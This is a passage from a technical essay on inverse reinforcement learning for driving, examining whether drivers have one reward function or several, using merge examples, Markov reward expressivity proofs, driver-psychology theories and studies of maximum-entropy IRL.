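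For the merge, let c run from 0 for a driver with time to spare to 1 for one who is badly late, and set

weight on progress = 1 + 2c

weight on gap = 3 − 2c

with the weight on jerk fixed at −1. At c = 0 and c = 1 this reproduces the two columns of the merge table exactly. In between it makes a prediction that two separate reward functions do not. The returns are 6 + 8c for going first, 11 + 2c for creeping and 13 − 4c for yielding, so creeping is best whenever c lies between 1/3 and 5/6. If drivers really had this reward, moderately late drivers would straddle the lane line on purpose. If they had only two moods and chose the best option in each, none of them would.

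It can also be unclear whether a change of circumstances has changed a driver's objectives. Arora and Doshi suggest modelling a driver in the rightmost lane of a freeway with different reward functions before, during and after the point where another lane joins. But the map shows where the lanes join, so a single reward function with position as an input would work as well. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that context typically alters how much each feature matters to people without changing their preferences. In their example, a kitchen robot's owner always cares about safety, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The robot first learns how stove heat reshapes the distance feature, then how much weight to give the reshaped feature against others.

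In tests with simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. However, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built the simulated users to have fixed preferences over reshaped features, so the tests show the benefit if real people have such preferences, not whether they do. In the simplest cases, behaviour can't reveal whether they do, because a reward in which lateness triples the weight on progress gives every drive the same score as one in which the weight stays fixed and each metre of progress counts three times when the driver is late.

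### Averaging actions and averaging utilities

A designer who has data from both hurried and relaxed drivers may end up averaging them, deliberately or not. What comes out depends on what the designer averages. Suppose the two kinds of driver are equally common and value the options as follows:

| Option | Value to a hurried driver | Value to a relaxed driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 10 | 0 | 5 |
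| Yield | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Creep halfway in | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the drivers' *actions* gives creeping. Suppose that after three seconds the hurried driver has moved 3.5 metres sideways, a full lane, and the relaxed driver hasn't moved sideways at all. A model that must predict a single position and is penalised by its squared error does best on average by predicting 1.75 metres. That puts the car on the lane line, an outcome both drivers value at 1. The last column of the table averages the drivers' *utilities* instead, and there going first and yielding tie, while creeping scores far lower.

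A common remedy is to predict a distribution of actions instead of a single action. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues tested this on Bench2Drive with a system that outputs steering, throttle and brake directly. A version that predicted one action scored 67.45, while a version that learned a distribution and drew one action from it at random scored 70.14. Drawing several candidates and keeping the one with the smallest average distance from the rest raised the score to 77.90.

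So most of the gain came from choosing the candidate that agreed best with the others, and that rule can still select a compromise. Suppose three candidates steer into the lane, three stay on the ramp and one steers halfway. If the rule compares only steering angles, it picks the halfway candidate, which is closest to the others on average. Learning a distribution avoids this only if compromises are rare enough in the data that the system rarely samples one.

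If creeping were instead worth 6 to both drivers, the averages in the table would become 5, 5 and 6, and creeping would have the highest average although neither driver would choose it. Returns are linear in the weights, so averaging the weights also averages the returns. This is why averaging the two sets of weights from the merge table favoured creeping.

Creeping is a mistake here if the car knows whether its passenger is hurried or relaxed, because it could go first for hurried people and yield for relaxed ones, and everybody would get 10. If the car can't tell, going first and yielding each have an expected value of 5, so creeping is better because it always gives 6. If p is the probability that the passenger is hurried, going first is worth 10p, so it beats creeping when p is above 0.6, and yielding beats creeping when p is below 0.4. With the original value of 1 for creeping, creeping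 is not the best choice for any p.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as whether a driver was late. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. If a designer fits one utility function to people's numerical ratings by least squares, the result is the average of u(a, z) over z, as in the last column of the table.

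Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method of fitting a utility function to pairwise choices ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. Suppose a hurried driver ranks going first above creeping and creeping above yielding, and a relaxed driver has the reverse order. Each option wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so all three tie. They tie whether creeping is worth 1 or 6, because a comparison records which option someone preferred but not by how much. From error-free comparisons alone, a designer couldn't tell whether creeping was a decent compromise or nearly the worst outcome for everyone. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, their answers do carry some information about how strongly they prefer one option.

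### Adding the mode to the state

A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that one reward function is enough. Call the driver's mode m, and define a bigger state that consists of the old state s together with m. Then let

R(s, m, a) = Rₘ(s, a)

where Rₘ is the reward function for mode m and a is the action. R is a single function. It contains the hurried driver's reward and the relaxed driver's reward and uses whichever applies. The same construction works for any number of modes and any pattern of switching, so as a piece of mathematics the sceptic is right.

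This rewriting is harmless when the car can look up the mode. For example, a passenger might press a button marked "in a hurry", or the car might have access to a flight time. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shows one practical way to organise such a reward. It combines safety, progress and comfort in an automaton, a machine with internal states and rules for moving between them, so that rewards can differ with context, such as the weather. The designer can then check properties of the whole design before training, such as that the penalty for unsafe behaviour always exceeds the sum of the other rewards.

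When the mode is hidden, the equation still holds, but the car can't choose an action from it alone because it doesn't know m. Researchers have studied this as a *hidden-mode Markov decision process*. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes it as a process with a few modes, only one of which is active at a time, where an agent can estimate the active mode only from past observations. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a version in which both the rewards and the way the world responds depend on the hidden mode, and the next mode is random, with probabilities that depend on the current one. According to *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020), every hidden-mode process has an equivalent *partially observable* process, the standard model for an agent that can't see the full state. So when the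 mode is added to the state, the problem of having several rewards becomes the problem of inferring the mode.

Even when the reward function stays the same, the car's best action can depend on how strongly a request indicates that the passenger is in a hurry. Using the values of 10, 0 and 6 again, if 80% of hurried passengers and 20% of relaxed ones ask for the fastest route, a car that starts with even odds and receives this request should put the probability of hurry at 0.8. Going first is then worth 8, compared with 6 for creeping, so the car should go first. If 55% of hurried passengers and 45% of relaxed ones made the request, the probability would be only 0.55. Going first would then be worth 5.5, and the car should creep.

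When the mode is hidden, the car's choice also depends on more than how each driver ranks the options. Doubling every value for the hurried driver, to 20, 0 and 12, doesn't change that driver's preference for going first, and a car that could detect the mode would behave exactly as before. But at even odds the averages become 10 for going first, 5 for yielding and 9 for creeping, so a car that can't detect the mode goes first instead of creeping. Somebody therefore has to decide how the units in one mode compare with those in the other.

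Adding a constant can also matter if the car's own driving affects the mood, as other cars' driving does in Bıyık's example. If every option gets 5 extra points in the hurried mode, a hurried passenger still ranks the options the same way, but a car that maximises the total could gain by making its passenger hurried, perhaps by driving slowly on the way to the ramp.

The claim that one reward always suffices is also unfalsifiable if anything may go into the context. Whatever the driver does, an analyst can include a variable for "is about to go first" and reward the driver for doing so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note a similar problem with a weak definition of what it means for a reward to express a task. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function, so finding such a reward shows very little.

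The claim becomes informative when the analyst chooses the inputs in advance and then predicts behaviour in circumstances absent from the data. Belogolovsky and colleagues tested their contextual rewards this way, on toy problems and on a model of sepsis treatment built from real data. Their method generalised to new contexts, while directly copying the experts' actions did poorly. An equivalent test for driving would need a record of the circumstances that matter to drivers, such as their appointments, but traffic recordings such as the NGSIM data contain positions and speeds without that information.

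### Two junctions and no memory

The sceptic's argument relies on expanding the state to include whatever is needed. If a designer keeps the state fixed, some ordinary goals have no reward function. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend on the current state and action but not on history, the usual kind in reinforcement learning. They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some reward could make all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. One task that no such reward can express is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do.

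A driving version needs two junctions. Suppose a passenger is happy with an assertive car that goes first at both, and equally happy with a cautious car that yields at both, but dislikes a car that does one of each. The car has no memory, so its state at the second junction is the same whatever it did at the first. Let g₁ and y₁ be the rewards for going and yielding at the first junction, and g₂ and y₂ the rewards at the second. The two consistent policies must have the same return, V:

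g₁ + g₂ = V

y₁ + y₂ = V

and the two mixed policies must do worse:

g₁ + y₂ < V

y₁ + g₂ < V

Adding the two inequalities gives g₁ + g₂ + y₁ + y₂ < 2V, but adding the two equations gives g₁ + g₂ + y₁ + y₂ = 2V. These contradict each other, so no such rewards exist. Discounting doesn't remove the contradiction, because it only rescales the rewards at the second junction.

Letting the consistent policies have different returns doesn't help either, as long as both must beat both mixed ones. The two consistent returns always add up to the same total as the two mixed returns, so they can't both be larger than both mixed returns. This relaxation does make it possible to write a reward for some other tasks. If the passenger would accept anything except going first at both junctions, a designer can give 1 point for each yield and nothing for going first. Yielding twice then earns 2, each mixed policy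 earns 1, and going first twice earns 0. No reward could make the three acceptable policies equally good and still rank them above going first twice.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They generated random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike, as they would be if a designer wanted to allow two very different styles of driving. Random tasks in tiny environments are weak evidence of how often the problem arises on real roads. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts the same proof to show limits in several other ways of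 specifying objectives.

The obstacle disappears if the state includes the driver's earlier choice. The second junction then becomes two states, "arrived after going first" and "arrived after yielding". Suppose the driver earns 1 point at the second junction for repeating the earlier choice, 0 for changing it, and nothing at the first junction. Going twice and yielding twice each earn 1, and both mixed policies earn 0. The proof no longer applies because the reward for going at the second junction now depends on what the driver did at the first.

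The size of the problem depends on how much information the car has to store. A full record of its choices at 20 junctions would have more than a million possible values, but to be consistent, the car only needs to store its first choice. Unlike the passenger's mood, that choice is always available to the car.

Combining objectives can create a need for memory even when each objective is simple by itself. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. The total value is 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, and 3.20 for playing one day and then working forever, so the last plan is best. But without memory, the person can't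 distinguish tomorrow from today, so they play every day, which is the worst of the three plans. Pitis shows that adding one parameter per objective to the state avoids this. A car that serves people with different degrees of impatience could face the same problem.

Even with a memory of past actions, a single reward can't represent every way of combining objectives. Skalse and Abate proved that if a per-step reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several separate rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. Some reasonable rankings can't be reproduced by a weighted sum, such as ranking each policy by how well it serves whoever does worst. In the first table of values, where creeping was worth 1, always going first gives relaxed people 0 and always yielding gives hurried people 0. Tossing a coin between the two gives each group 5 on average, so a designer who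 cared most about the worse-off group would rank the coin toss above both. No single reward can produce that ranking, with or without memory, because the expected return of a coin toss is never higher than that of the better of its two outcomes.

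## Whether drivers change their objectives or only their circumstances

Suppose a driver goes first at the ramp on Monday and yields there on Tuesday. The driver's weights may have changed overnight, or they may have stayed the same while the traffic, the driver's estimate of the danger or the driver's alertness changed. To imitate this driver, a car would need a way to detect moods in the first case and a fuller description of the road and the driver in the second.

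The two merges alone can't settle it. With weights of 3, 1 and −1, going first earned 14 in the merge table and yielding earned 9. Leave creeping aside, and suppose that a crash would cost the driver C points and that the driver believes going first will cause one with probability q. Going first is then worth

14 − qC

and the driver goes whenever qC is below 5. With C = 100, a driver who puts the chance of a crash at 2% goes first (12 against 9), and one who puts it at 8% yields (6 against 9). But a driver who still puts the chance at 2% and has come to dislike crashes four times as much, so that C = 400, also yields, with the same 6 against 9. The choice depends only on the product of the belief and the weight. Watching more merges like this one won't separate them unless somebody measures one of the two independently.

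A driver whose train leaves in ten minutes may care about catching it only as much as on any other day, but each second on the ramp now matters more. Whether the driver's objective has changed depends on whether the analyst includes the deadline in the state, as the state-augmentation argument implies. A workable convention is that a driver's objective has changed if they trade speed against gap and comfort at a different rate on the same road, in the same traffic, with the same beliefs and abilities.

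That convention suggests an experiment. The experimenter offers a driver gaps of many sizes at one junction and finds the smallest one the driver accepts, then gives the driver a reason to hurry and measures again. If the smallest accepted gap falls from six seconds to five, but the driver's estimates of when the other car will arrive do not change, the weights have changed. A final round without the reason to hurry would show whether practice caused the drop.

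*How Sure is the Driver?* describes the half of this experiment in which the traffic varied while the stakes stayed the same. Seventeen drivers chose whether to turn left ahead of an oncoming car or wait for it. In a single regression with fixed coefficients, each extra second before the other car's arrival raised the odds of going by about 20%, and each extra 40 metres of distance roughly doubled them. So a driver who sometimes goes and sometimes waits doesn't necessarily have two objectives.

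The effect of distance also hints that beliefs play a role. Drivers were more likely to turn when the approaching car was further away, even if its arrival time was the same. A more distant car must be travelling faster to arrive in that time, so drivers had no more time to turn and a crash would be worse. A habit of judging time by distance would explain their choice, but a fixed dislike of crashes doesn't.

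### What drivers try to keep steady

Psychologists disagreed about which quantity drivers regulate well before anyone fitted a reward function to traffic data. An analyst who picks the wrong quantity can conclude that a driver's objective has changed when it has not.

Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis*, from 1982, holds that each driver has a target level of risk. The driver compares it with the risk they perceive and adjusts their driving until the two match, much as a thermostat does with temperature. As a reward, this is roughly

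R = −(perceived risk − target risk)²

If such a driver gets better brakes, they will follow more closely, because the old gap now feels safer than it needs to. An analyst who models the driver's reward with only speed and gap would conclude that the driver now cares less about gaps, even though the driver's objective has not changed. Being late, however, does change the objective, because Wilde let the target level of risk depend on what the driver stands to gain from taking risks, so a late driver has a higher target. Critics have long disputed the theory's strongest implication, that drivers cancel out safety improvements altogether.

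In the *zero-risk* theory that Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala developed in the 1970s, drivers normally perceive no risk at all. They drive to satisfy other motives, such as getting somewhere or enjoying speed, until some warning threshold is crossed, and then they back off. The matching reward is

R = other motives − K × max(0, perceived risk − threshold)

where K is large. On a quiet drive the second term is always zero, so the recording contains no information about K beyond the fact that the driver stayed clear of the threshold. A linear model fitted to that drive might find that the driver is indifferent to risk. Fitted to a drive in heavy rain, it might find that the same driver cares about little else.

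In Ray Fuller's *task-capability* account, from the 2000s, drivers keep difficulty, rather than risk, within a range they prefer, mostly by changing speed. Driving is hard when the demands of the road come close to what the driver can do at that moment. Fatigue or a phone call reduces capability, so the driver slows down to make the task easy enough again. To model this with a fixed reward, an analyst needs a measure of the driver's condition, which roadside cameras don't provide.

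A satisficing driver, to use the word Herbert Simon coined in the 1950s, keeps speed, gap and comfort within acceptable bounds without maximising anything. Suppose a driver accepts any following gap between 1 and 2.5 seconds, and keeps 1.2 seconds on Monday and 2.3 on Tuesday. Fitting each day separately would produce a bold driver and a timid one. It is more accurate to say that the driver has a single set of bounds and ends up somewhere inside it almost by chance. One can write the bounds as a reward of 1 inside and 0 outside, but a method that assumes a weighted sum of features will never find that reward.

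Widening a road would help to tell these theories apart. In Wilde's theory, drivers speed up until the risk feels the same as before. In Fuller's, they speed up until driving feels as difficult as before. In Näätänen and Summala's, they speed up only as much as their other motives lead them to. A satisficing driver may keep to the old speed, since it was already acceptable.

### Turning preferences into a cost

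Lubashevsky, Wagner and Mahnke (2002), in *Towards the fundamentals of car following theory*, tried to derive a driver's cost function from preferences instead of guessing one. They considered a driver following a car that travels at constant speed, with no overtaking. If the driver can compare any two combinations of gap and speed, a cost function exists that ranks them. The sizes of the costs mean very little at this stage, because a change such as squaring every (positive) cost leaves the ranking the same.

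They narrowed the possibilities by looking at whole drives. Suppose two drives pass through the same combinations of gap and speed, for the same length of time each, but in a different order. Lubashevsky and colleagues take the driver to be indifferent between them. The cost of a drive is then the cost of each state added up over time, which fixes the cost function up to its scale and a term that makes no difference to the driver's choices. To this they added some assumptions about what drivers like, and chose a simple formula that fits them:

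cost = (1 − v/v_max)² + (v/v_max)² × l/h

Here v is the car's speed, v_max is the highest speed that conditions allow, h is the gap and l is a length of one or two metres. The first part penalises slowness, and the second penalises speed at close range. For a given gap, the total penalty is lowest at a speed of v_max × h/(h + l). With v_max at 30 metres per second and l at 2 metres, a driver with the same preferences would choose 27 metres per second for an 18-metre gap and 28.5 for a 38-metre gap.

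Lubashevsky and colleagues' assumption about order matters for whether objectives change. It excludes drivers like Bıyık's frustrated driver, who lets one car cut in and then closes the gap on the next, because that driver's willingness to yield depends on what has already happened. They didn't show that such drivers are rare.

At the end of the paper they relax the assumption that drivers optimise perfectly. A real driver can't perceive tiny differences in how well a drive is going, so they add a threshold below which the driver holds the current acceleration. If the gap is ideal and the car isn't accelerating, the driver ignores any speed difference smaller than some small fraction of v_max. At 5%, for example, a driver with a v_max of 30 metres per second would tolerate a difference of 1.5 metres per second. The resulting behaviour looks a lot like satisficing, but this driver has a best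 option and just can't tell how far away it is. In either case, some of the variation in a driver's record doesn't come from the weights.

### Paying drivers to hurry

The study closest to the experiment described above took place on public roads in China. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A study on young male drivers' performance and cognitive shifts*, had 32 men aged 20 to 28 drive the same 7.1-kilometre urban route twice in the same instrumented car. The men first drove as they normally would. For the second drive, usually at the same hour the next day, the researchers offered 500 yuan to each of the five fastest. The route had 21 segments, ten around traffic lights and eleven between them.

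With the prize on offer, the men accelerated and braked more often and finished sooner. They saved time mainly between the lights, while the time they spent around the lights stayed about the same. Their heart rate and skin conductance showed no significant rise in anxiety. With only 32 people, this is weak evidence that they stayed calm, but it doesn't support the idea that stress simply made them drive worse. They seem to have accepted a rougher ride to save time, as they would if they gave progress more weight.

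The design doesn't fully rule out the rival explanation, because the unpaid drive typically came first and the drivers knew the route better when they were trying to win. Familiarity could account for some of the time saved, though I would expect it to make driving smoother, not rougher.

 Traffic also differed from one day to the next.

The drivers traded comfort for time at a new rate on the same road, which is a change of objective under the convention above. This holds even if, as a sceptic could fairly say, their liking for money was fixed and the researchers paid them for speed. The experiment shows that young men can make this change when paid to, but not how often drivers make it unprompted, although about 88% of the 99 men in the accompanying survey said they had driven in a hurry on urban roads with traffic lights.

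The same study shows how beliefs can produce hurried driving. Before the experiment, about 78% of the men surveyed thought that aggressive driving shortened trips with many traffic lights. When Huang, Yao and colleagues told all 99 respondents what the experiment had found, 72.7% agreed that driving aggressively made little difference to time around the lights and said they were willing to change. The researchers recorded only this intention, but if the drivers did drive more gently afterwards, they would have done so without caring any less about arriving early.

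*I'll Show You the Way* studied social pressure in a driving simulator. Drivers who had to follow a friend's car took turns faster and more erratically than drivers following a navigation system, and accelerated harder through intersections. More of them also cut in front of a pedestrian instead of waiting. Their decisions didn't differ in the other two critical events, a left turn across traffic and a yellow light. Following a friend may make people care less about pedestrians. It may equally leave their objectives unchanged and alter only their circumstances, since a driver who waits may lose sight of the friend and no longer know the way, and watching the friend's car takes attention away from everything else. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

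### When the features are wrong

Researchers can look for changing objectives by fitting reward functions in different situations and comparing the results. *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions* (Naumann, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that cost functions differed substantially across driving scenarios, according to *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021).

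Separate rewards may be the practical choice, but a difference between them is poor evidence that anybody's objective changed. A comparison between situations doesn't necessarily involve the same driver in each. Even for one driver, the weights can differ because the reward uses the wrong features. For example, a driver who always keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds is 15 metres behind the car ahead at 10 metres per second and 45 metres behind it at 30. A reward that measures the gap in metres has to treat this driver as wanting much more distance on the freeway than in town, even though the preferred gap in seconds is the same.

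Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, provide a striking example of how much one missing feature can matter. They took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California, used 100 to learn a cost function, and kept 53 for testing. One version had terms for speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and safety. The other also had a *courtesy* term, which measures how much worse off the merging car leaves another driver:

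courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

The courtesy term compares how other drivers fare with how they would have fared in an alternative world, which might be one where the merging car isn't there or one where it carries on as before. Because the term uses a maximum, a driver gets no credit for leaving others better off than they would have been. On the test set, paths planned with the courtesy term were closer to the human paths and left more room for the car behind than paths planned without it.

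The learned weights changed too. A larger weight means a heavier penalty, and both versions set the weight on reaching the target lane to 1.

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation from speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | none | 98,900 |

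Both columns describe the same drivers making the same lane changes. Without the courtesy term, the drivers appear to care a great deal about speed and little about jerk. Adding the term reverses this, raising the weight on jerk relative to speed more than ten-thousandfold. If the columns were labelled "rush hour" and "Sunday", readers would think the drivers' mood had changed.

A courteous driver with fixed weights will also yield in some situations and go first in others. In Sun and colleagues' one-tenth-scale simulator, a courteous car merged ahead of a human driver when both started at 0.85 metres per second, and behind when both started at 0.9. The researchers attribute the difference to the human driver's speed. None of this proves that real drivers never switch objectives, since the researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody and didn't look for switching.

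Siebinga and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to learn a separate set of weights from each of 5,581 left lane changes in drone recordings of German highways. They used features from an earlier design for automated cars. The procedure failed on 41% of the lane changes. For each of the remaining 3,279, they put a simulated driver with the learned weights into the original situation and gave it perfect knowledge of what the surrounding cars would do. Only 40.2% of the simulated drivers changed lane as the human had, while 26.7% collided, 15.0% left the road and 18.1% stayed in their lane.

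Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the feature for closeness to other cars. A human moving into a busy lane passes through the zone that this feature penalises, and since the zone's shape is fixed, the method can explain the move only by giving collisions a low weight. The simulated driver then has no reason to enter the zone, stays behind the slower car ahead, and runs into it. They blame the features rather than the weights, though their simulated drivers also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which probably contributed. If one person had made two of these lane changes, one into an empty lane and one into a crowded one, the method could have inferred that a careful driver had become reckless.

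### One driver in light and heavy traffic

Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity as Quantum-Inspired Representation*, let the description of a single driver change from moment to moment. They object to labels such as "aggressive" and "timid" because people move between ways of driving as conditions change. Their data cover 4,360 human-driven vehicles (3,083 on a freeway and 1,277 at an urban intersection), observed every tenth of a second for about 73 seconds per vehicle.

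The model describes driving by three numbers, which are speed relative to the car ahead, acceleration and gap. From these it learns four behavioural profiles that all drivers share. Each profile is a *density matrix*, a mathematical object from quantum mechanics that can represent a blend of several patterns. Four measurements of context determine how strongly each profile applies: proximity to pedestrians, proximity to a stop sign, traffic density and the average speed nearby. At every step, the model updates its description of the driver by

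new prediction = (1 − α) × previous description + α × profiles weighted by context

and then corrects the prediction with what the driver actually did. The number α sets how quickly context overrides the driver's recent past.

Four profiles fitted better than three, and a fifth added nothing. One profile, with an average gap of 83 metres, applies mainly in light traffic, and another, with an average gap of 44 metres, replaces it as density rises. The model can therefore move the same driver between profiles within a minute, but the profiles describe behaviour, not rewards. A driver with fixed reward weights would also leave 83 metres on an open road and 44 in a queue, because a queue has less room. The context coefficients are also the same for every driver, so the model is closer to a single rule that takes circumstances as an input than to a model of a driver with several objectives.

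The third profile is more suggestive because it blends a relaxed pattern, with an average gap of 53 metres, and a more assertive one, with 41 metres, and context affects it only weakly. An unmeasured factor presumably determines which pattern a driver follows, perhaps a mood, a lasting difference between people or a feature of the road. Elayan and Kontar leave tests that isolate the effect of context to future work.

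### A minute of each driver

Many researchers assume that a driver's weights are constant. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that highway driving is "relatively settled" and that a driver's preferences shouldn't change much over the period they study. The assumption is reasonable for their data, because they follow each car on US Highway 101 for only 50 to 70 seconds, and few drivers' priorities change in that time. They concede at the end of the paper that the assumption may not hold in the real world.

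Their main result is that personal rewards predicted drivers' movements better than a general one. They learned a personal reward for each of 100 vehicles and one general reward from 20 vehicles, then used both to predict where a car would be five seconds later. Measured by the best of the three most likely predictions, the average error was 2.68 metres with the general reward and 2.07 metres with personal rewards, which is 23% lower (p < 0.001). The general reward was still much better than a standard pair of traffic models, whose error was 4.50 metres, so drivers evidently have a lot in common.

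The comparison probably makes the personal rewards look better than they are. Huang, Wu and Lv cut each car's minute of driving into 50 five-second pieces, which must overlap to fit, and randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing. Many test pieces must therefore share some of their seconds with training pieces from the same car.

Even a clean version of the test couldn't say whether it had found 100 personalities or 100 Wednesday mornings. Write the weight on progress that an analyst estimates for driver i on trip j as

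wᵢⱼ = average + bᵢ + tᵢⱼ

where bᵢ is the driver's lasting difference from other people and tᵢⱼ is whatever was particular to that trip. With one trip per driver, the analyst sees only the total spread, var(b) + var(t). A second trip allows the two to be separated, because if the trip effects are independent, the covariance between a driver's two estimates equals var(b). If the total variance were 4 and the covariance 3, lasting differences would account for three quarters of the spread. The last quarter would still combine changed weights with missing features and estimation error.

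Traffic cameras rarely provide a second trip known to be by the same driver, because they don't recognise drivers who return. The evidence that drivers differ from each other therefore partly reflects differences between occasions, though it draws on more data than the evidence that individual drivers change. The latter rests mainly on a study by Huang, Yao and colleagues, in which 32 young men made a second trip and drove as though time had become more valuable to them.

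That is good evidence that a driver's trade-offs can change, but it doesn't show that drivers switch between a few distinct objectives, because an experiment with two conditions will produce two averages either way. Adding a third condition with a smaller prize would be more informative. If the weight on progress rises smoothly with the stakes, most drivers should give progress an intermediate weight in that condition. If drivers have a hurried mode and a relaxed one, some should drive as they did for the full prize and the rest as they did for no prize.

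## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers when it assumes one reward

Most studies that infer rewards from driving data assume that a single reward function produced the data they fit. They usually fit one function to all the drivers in a recording, although some fit a separate function to each driver. The standard method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ziebart and colleagues applied it to Pittsburgh cab routes in 2008, and Gammelli and colleagues still teach it in their 2026 textbook.

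### From average features to weights

Let f(ξ) stand for the feature totals of a trajectory ξ, and let f̄ be the average of those totals over the recorded drives. Many probability distributions over trajectories would have the same averages. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the one with the highest entropy,

H = −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ)

which is the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the data. To find it, attach a multiplier w to the condition that the averages match and a multiplier μ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero:

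−log P(ξ) − 1 + w · f(ξ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(ξ) gives the exponential model:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ξ′)), summed over every possible trajectory ξ′

So far w is only a list of multipliers. We can interpret it as describing a driver's aims if we treat w · f(ξ) as the trajectory's return and assume the driver is more likely to choose trajectories with higher returns. Each extra point of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

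To fit the weights, the analyst maximises the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories. If they all start from the same situation, this is

L(w) = w · f̄ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(ξ | w) f(ξ), which is the average the model expects. The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = f̄ − expected features under w

or observed features minus expected features, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also sets out. If drivers went faster than the model expects, the weight on speed goes up, and the fitting stops when the two averages agree. L has no false peaks, so the starting weights don't affect the best fit.

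In the earlier freeway merge example, suppose the reward has one feature, speed, which is 1 for going first, 0.5 for creeping halfway in and 0 for yielding. Of ten drivers, six go first, two creep and two yield, so the observed average is 0.7. With a weight of 0, the model's expected average is 0.5, so the gradient is the difference, 0.2. Raising the weight to about 1.28 brings the expected average up to 0.7. The model then predicts that 55% of drivers go first, 29% creep and 15% yield. It matches the average speed but overpredicts creeping, which only 20% of drivers did, because the fit only had to match the average.

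The method's formula contains one set of weights, and its distribution is over trajectories. Some descriptions, including Gammelli and colleagues' textbook, say instead that the method finds a distribution over reward functions, which could wrongly suggest that it already handles drivers with different objectives.

### Sampling the alternatives

Nobody can compute Z(w) exactly for a real car, because it covers every combination of steering and acceleration. Driving researchers replace it with a sum over a sample of candidate trajectories. Huang, Wu and Lv did this in their study of US Highway 101, which compared personal and shared rewards. They generated about 30 smooth candidates for each five-second scene by combining target speeds within 5 metres per second of the current speed with staying in lane or moving to either side.

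The learned weights depend on this list of candidate trajectories. Suppose a sampler produces one trajectory that goes first, one that yields and two nearly identical ones that creep. With all weights at zero, the model gives creeping a probability of one half instead of one third, only because the sampler produced two versions of it. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin held roughly the same number of candidates. This made the human trajectories in their test set more likely under the learned reward, in free driving and in merging.

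Other drivers would have reacted to each candidate manoeuvre, so Huang, Wu and Lv simulated those reactions with a standard car-following model. When they instead had the other cars repeat their recorded movements, the shared reward fitted the training data slightly better, but its test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They suggest that replay makes some reasonable manoeuvres look like crashes, because a replayed car keeps going where a real driver would have braked.

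Sampling also affects what can be learned about crashes from the data. Wu and colleagues' sampler is designed to generate only collision-free paths, and their reward has no collision term. Huang, Wu and Lv included collisions but set the weight to −10 by hand because this gave better accuracy than learning it. Neither study therefore derived a crash penalty from human driving. Knox and colleagues found in their audit that this penalty was badly off in hand-written rewards.

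### Pooling drivers with opposite aims

Wu and colleagues describe their learned reward as "essentially an averaged result" over the demonstrations and say they leave out differences between drivers and changes within a drive. How much this matters depends on how the drivers differ.

Suppose half the drivers at the ramp have a weight of +4 on speed and half have −4. Every driver follows the exponential model exactly, and an analyst who doesn't know about the two groups fits one weight to all the drivers.

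| Option | Speed | Drivers with +4 | Drivers with −4 | Everyone | Single fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 1 | 87% | 2% | 44% | 33% |
| Creep halfway in | 0.5 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 33% |
| Yield | 0 | 2% | 87% | 44% | 33% |

The average speed across all drivers is 0.5. Only a weight of 0 gives that average, because the expected speed always rises with the weight. The fitted driver is therefore indifferent to speed, although every real driver cares about it a great deal, and the model overestimates the probability of creeping by a factor of almost three. Recording another million merges would only make the analyst more certain that the weight is 0.

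The method averages the features of drivers' behaviour and finds the weight that reproduces that average. This is generally not the average of the drivers' weights. If three quarters of the drivers had a weight of +4 and the rest had −4, the average weight would be 2, but the best single fit would be about 1.4. That fit still predicts that 29% of drivers creep, when the true figure is 12%.

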